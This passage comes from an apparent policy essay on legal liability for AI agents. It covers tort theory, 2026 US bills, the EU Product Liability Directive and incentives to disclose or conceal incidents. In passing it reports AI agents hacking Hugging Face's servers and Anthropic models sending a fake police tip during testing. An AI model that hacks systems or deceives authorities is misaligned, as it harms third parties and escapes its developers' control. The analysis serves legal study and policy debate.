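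Weil answered that a statute could settle the rules before any accident, and that compulsory insurance would protect the public by having an insurer judge the risk more cautiously than an overconfident developer would. Regulators can require known precautions, but a company that expects to pay for its risks also has a reason to look for new ones. Weil also argues that a divided country can adopt liability more easily because it doesn't depend on agreement about how dangerous AI is. This is less true of punitive damages for a catastrophe than of ordinary damages, since a jury has to settle much the same disagreement before it can set an amount.

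Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, still lists several problems that liability can't solve. Safety research benefits every company, so each has too little reason to pay for it. Some causal chains are too long for a lawsuit, as when one company publishes its methods and a rival then rushes out an unsafe model to stay ahead. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that run their own AI systems respond more to politics than to damages. Weil recommends subsidies, treaties and some direct regulation for these problems, so the disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues is about which tool to rely on most.

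Ramakrishnan's 2026 article adds an argument against strict liability itself. Suppose a developer has $5 billion, a possible catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm, and the developer can choose among three levels of safety:

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability | Society's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
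| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures. Under negligence, the developer chooses the advanced measures if a court would accept them as reasonable, because they cost $50 million and end its liability. If the court demanded the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to stay with the basic measures at $60 million than to spend $200 million, so these figures don't support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence would encourage the comprehensive measures too. Negligence therefore helps with an unpayable loss only when the precautions are fairly cheap.

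Dean Ball, a policy researcher who worries that lawsuits will hold back useful AI, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional) that liability alone "only weakly incentivizes" companies to prevent extreme losses, because managers tend to put them out of mind. For everyday harms, Ball would let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers, including payments to outsiders. For catastrophes, Ball suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards that protect companies from lawsuits if they comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) goes further and proposes that private bodies, overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of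 the models, which would remove much of the pressure that Weil wants to increase.

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in The Wall Street Journal for building on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that liability could not remain the main safeguard against them. Weil's objection to regulation is that nobody knows what rules would make a very capable system safe. Ramakrishnan answers that, even before anyone knows those rules, the law can require developers to investigate their risks and give independent inspectors the power to check that they do.

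## Liability bills and laws for AI agents in the United States and Europe

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified to Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Two months later, officials in the same administration urged federal agencies to limit AI companies' potential liability to regulators, because the threat of punishment could discourage them from reporting incidents.

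### The administration's bet on existing law

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, agreed with Bessent that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Many Republicans also feared that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China.

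On September 29, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord that endorsed outside auditors and safety precautions. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

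It is also unclear which law the task force had in mind. Nine days earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told a Senate subcommittee that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile power exploits them. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may offer no clear answer when AI agents do the hacking.

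The administration would leave the ordinary negligence rules in place. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether those rules are adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from AI agents (Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*). Weil thinks they are inadequate, and in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) he calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The administration adopted the argument for liability but left out strict liability and compulsory insurance.

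### Why agencies heard the opposite in November

On November 12, task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They argued that existing standards for punishing companies might be outdated and might have a "chilling effect" on information sharing, according to an unnamed official quoted in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

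Regulators, insurers and other companies learn to predict accidents by studying past ones, but, as the officials recognized, a company that reports an accident may be giving evidence to the people who will make it pay. Suppose a company's agent has done $10 million of harm to strangers who don't know whose agent it was. An agency would fine the company $5 million, and if the company keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that someone will trace the harm to it. The table compares reporting with silence, with and without a promise to waive the fine for companies that come forward. It also includes a near miss.

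| Incident | Fine waived for those who report? | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million of harm | No | $15 million | $3 million |
| $10 million of harm | Yes | $10 million | $3 million |
| Near miss | No | $5 million | $1 million |
| Near miss | Yes | $0 | $1 million |

The waiver changes the company's choice only for the near miss. That is still valuable, because near misses are cheap warnings. When there are victims to compensate, the company stays silent unless the law also punishes concealment. If *H* is what the company pays when it reports, *K* is what it pays if someone catches it hiding the incident, and *d* is the chance of being caught, it reports only when

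*H* < *d* · *K*.

In the second row, *K* would have to exceed $50 million, so the law would need to add a concealment penalty of more than $35 million to the damages and the ordinary fine.

A waiver also fails if companies get it without reporting anything. If agencies stopped fining everyone for a year, a company that had a near miss would have no reason to report it. American aviation avoids this problem by making protection conditional on reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an accidental violation to a confidential NASA program within ten days. The protection excludes crimes and accidents, and injured passengers can still sue.

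The November advice concerned only federal regulators, so it did not reduce the threat from private lawsuits or states. California sued OpenAI four days later.

The choice of liability rule also affects what companies disclose. Under negligence, proof that staff knew of a danger, such as OpenAI's record of the alarm on June 27, is among the most damaging records a company can hold. Under strict liability, the company owes the same amount whether or not anyone knew, so it has less to fear from its own safety tests. It still has a reason to hide its agent's involvement, and punitive damages would make proof of knowledge expensive again. Once a company publishes an incident, its rivals can no longer call a similar accident unforeseeable. That should make them more careful, but it also gives the whole industry a reason to keep incidents private.

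### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make AI companies pay. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1 in response to the Hugging Face break-in and other hacks by AI agents. At a hearing the day before, Hawley said the people who make an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank should be responsible, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would amend the federal hacking law to cover both operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to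 葉's Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026).

This would remove the main obstacle to using the hacking law against OpenAI, since nobody would have to prove that a person there meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. But a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's sandbox was reasonable, and the penalties could be criminal as well as civil. If executives could go to prison for failing to take reasonable care, they would have a strong reason to prevent hacks and an equally strong reason to keep quiet about them.

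Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers strictly liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*) and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Of the federal proposals, it comes closest to the argument for making developers pay for harm after it happens instead of trying to predict it.

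The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It pairs liability with ex ante regulation, a combination that Shavell's model supports. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

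Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, mainly with chatbots in mind. It would create a federal version of product liability. The bill "does not prescribe certain steps" for developers to take, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, and relies on the prospect of paying damages to make them careful.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also make the developer strictly liable for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous at the time of sale or distribution. The bill covers financial and reputational harm as well as injuries and property damage, so a company like Hugging Face would not need to show that its losses counted as property damage. It also treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part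 of a product's design, which would make it harder for a developer to avoid responsibility for what its model learned.

However, foreseeability still matters in proving a design defect, because a victim must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The strict liability rule also would not cover an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's.

Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers would be liable if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. They would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Suppose a shop buys an agent from a start-up, a defect in the agent costs strangers $1 million, and the start-up goes bankrupt. The shop could owe the whole $1 million, even if it did nothing wrong. Deployers would therefore have a reason to prefer developers with money or insurance. If the shop had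 instead bought the agent from a wealthy developer and used it as intended, the court would have to dismiss the shop, even if it had ignored the agent for weeks.

When both are at fault, the bill would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss. A court that took "portion" literally would first have to divide the harm, which judges in DES and Superfund cases found difficult even when the harm came from pills or barrels of waste.

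The table compares the four bills with a model bill for state legislatures that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026.

| Proposal | Who pays | Under which standard | For which harms | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Knowledge for operators, lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Hacking | None reported |
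| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Strict liability | Harm that agents do to third parties | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | Liability for actions they did not intend | Models' unintended actions against third parties | None reported |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Negligence, broken promises, and strict liability for defects | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and distress | None |
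| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers | Strict liability | Catastrophes | None |

The lack of insurance matters most for the CLAIM Act and the model bill, since strict liability alone has little hold on judgment-proof companies.

### The model bill and its gaps

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. Developers couldn't defend themselves by showing that a model had acted unexpectedly. The act's thresholds are high, but the 100 deaths required need not happen at once. If one developer's models killed 120 people in separate accidents within 12 months, the total would count.

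But liability under the bill jumps at the thresholds. If an accident did $950 million of property damage and none of the other listed harms, the developer would owe nothing under the bill, but at $1.05 billion it would owe the full amount. When an accident is likely to cost between those two amounts, the developer has a very strong reason to keep the damage just below the threshold and much less reason to reduce it further. Negligence law, which the bill is meant to improve on, would still apply below the threshold.

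Every developer that contributed to a model's abilities would be jointly and severally liable, including the maker of an original model that another frontier developer adapted. Contribution suits would divide the damages according to how much of the harm each developer had caused. This works for a single model with several makers but is less useful when two unrelated models, each harmless alone, cause a disaster by interacting, because the rules for sharing damages assume that the developers worked on the same model. A court could hold both developers liable under general tort principles but would need its own method of dividing the loss.

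Deployers would owe nothing under the bill, as long as no frontier developer controlled them. The exemption also covers companies that "orchestrate" a model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users. The Future of Life Institute argues that these parties have little ability to test or fix the model, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto them. The bill would therefore cancel any contract that made someone else reimburse a frontier developer. The developer could still charge more for risky uses or refuse to serve a customer. But if it couldn't tell which customers were risky, it would have to raise the price for all of them, and a deployer that supervised its agents badly would pay no more per agent than a careful one.

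Under the bill, a developer that released a model anyone can download would be strictly liable for five years, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. The bill would therefore bring back the foreseeability requirement for the models that developers can least control after release.

### What the 10²⁶ threshold would miss

The model bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The number is in brackets so each state can choose its own. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less computation than that.

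The bill applies its computing threshold to the company, not to each model. Once a developer has done one run above the threshold, it is liable for every sufficiently dangerous general-purpose model it controls, however little computing each one took. Kaplan wrote that "most" Claude models were below the threshold, so at least one was presumably above it, and the bill would then cover all of Anthropic's sufficiently dangerous general-purpose models.

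The institute's summary describes a different rule, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That rule would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable. A law based on the summary instead of the bill would lose much of the bill's effect.

Even the bill's own wording would not cover a company that had never carried out such a large training run. As training becomes more efficient, more companies will be able to build dangerous models without crossing the computing threshold. The bill already applies only to models capable of causing a catastrophe, so the threshold mainly gives smaller companies the useful certainty that they are exempt. But it also makes a company's liability depend on how much computing it used instead of how much harm it could do.

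### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that substantially modifies the system outside the developer's control.

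A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider several circumstances, including two that matter especially for AI agents. One is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The other is the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including by connecting them. An agent that misbehaves when it interacts with other agents could therefore be defective, even if it works perfectly alone.

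The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

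A broader presumption helps victims when the technology is complex. Suppose a delivery robot swerves and breaks a pedestrian's leg, and the only evidence is a model with billions of parameters. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the pedestrian only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. But the company only has to disclose evidence it has, so disclosure helps victims less when the company kept no logs.

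When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. A company also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that an outsider's actions contributed to the damage. Both rules would help people hurt by two firms' agents.

The directive's limits exclude most of the losses that interacting agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data. Purely financial loss is excluded, as are property and data used only for work. A manufacturer is also not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defense that could easily cover a new kind of interaction between agents. Member states may remove that defense for some products.

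A second directive, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered some of these losses. It was meant to support ordinary claims based on fault, including claims by businesses and claims against deployers. If a victim showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed the causal link. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

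The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups and some governments had argued that it was unnecessary, given the new product rules and the EU's AI Act. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a mistake. Claims based on fault now depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

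The European plan closest to the full argument for liability never became a formal proposal. In October 2020, the European Parliament recommended making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. Operators included the business that used a system and the company that kept it running in the background. They would have been jointly liable and divided the compensation according to how much control each had over the risk. But the Parliament capped compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses, so operators would have had little reason to prevent larger accidents.

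### Developers or deployers?

Few of these bills and laws would cover losses from interaction. In the example from the section on the Flash Crash, two shops' pricing agents push each other's prices up without limit. No one hacked anything, so the AI Agent Accountability Act would not apply. The loss is too small for the model bill, and it is purely financial, so the European directive would not apply either. Under the AI LEAD Act, customers would have to show that an agent was defective, although each agent followed its shop's instructions. A strict rule like the CLAIM Act's might help, but a court would still have to choose between the developers. Most of these proposals would not hold the shops liable, even though the shops wrote the pricing rules.

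Most of the proposals assume that developers are better placed than deployers to prevent harm. This is partly true of harm from interactions between agents. If three developers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of all agents and agents meet at random, there is a 38% chance that both agents in a pair come from the same developer. That developer could test how copies of its own model behave together, and might see both sides of the exchange. A deployer with one agent among thousands almost never sees both sides. In the other 62% of meetings, each developer sees only its own agent's side, or nothing if its model was downloaded.

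Deployers choose how many agents to run, what those agents may spend and whom they may deal with. Suppose 10,000 deployers use a model, and each one's agents cause an expected $1,000 of harm a year to outsiders. For $2 million a year, the developer could build a loop detector that halves the harm, preventing $5 million of it. No single deployer would pay for that. A deployer could instead set a spending cap that halves its own $1,000 of harm. The cap costs $300 for half of the deployers, but $2,000 for the rest, whose agents need to make large purchases.

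If only the developer is liable, it builds the detector. It won't impose the cap on every deployer, because that would cost $11.5 million to prevent $5 million of harm, and it may not know which deployers could adopt the cap cheaply. If only the deployers are liable, half of them adopt the cap and nobody builds the detector. If the developer and deployers split the loss equally, the developer still builds the detector because it would save $2.5 million, but deployers don't adopt the cap because it would cost each of them at least $300 and save only $250.

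The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a second model bill, would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's share based on its actual contribution. The institute would thus hold only developers liable for catastrophes, but all three parties liable for defective products. There is a reasonable case for this difference, since a deployer could pay only a tiny part of a catastrophe's damages. But a deployer that might trigger a catastrophe would still have little reason to limit its agents.

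Pearson (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, would protect users further with a negligence shield, because AI is so complex and unpredictable. This is convincing for someone who asks a chatbot a question, but much less so for a company that gives a thousand agents access to its bank account, because the company can set a spending limit without understanding the model.

### The case against special rules for AI

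Critics of AI-specific liability mostly argue that it is too early or too broad. According to the California Assembly, the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet called the state's bill against blaming an AI system's autonomy premature and predicted that it would stifle innovation and increase liability. The legislature passed it anyway. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" framework for national policy that would not hold developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools. The framework includes a warning to Congress against open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits.

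Lawyers have also criticized the drafting of the AI LEAD Act. Bexis (2025), on a blog about defending drug and device makers, objected that the bill's findings apparently draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define "manifestly unreasonable", although victims can skip part of the proof if a design fits that term.

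Critics can also point to courts that have assigned liability without a special statute. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries, rejecting the defense that users could check the answers themselves. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". But Google had developed the system, run it and published its answers, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer.

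Ohm praised the common law's flexibility at the September hearing but still urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The two positions are compatible, since judges are unlikely to impose strict liability and only a legislature can require a whole industry to carry insurance. So far, the legislators who favor liability have mostly not proposed such a requirement.
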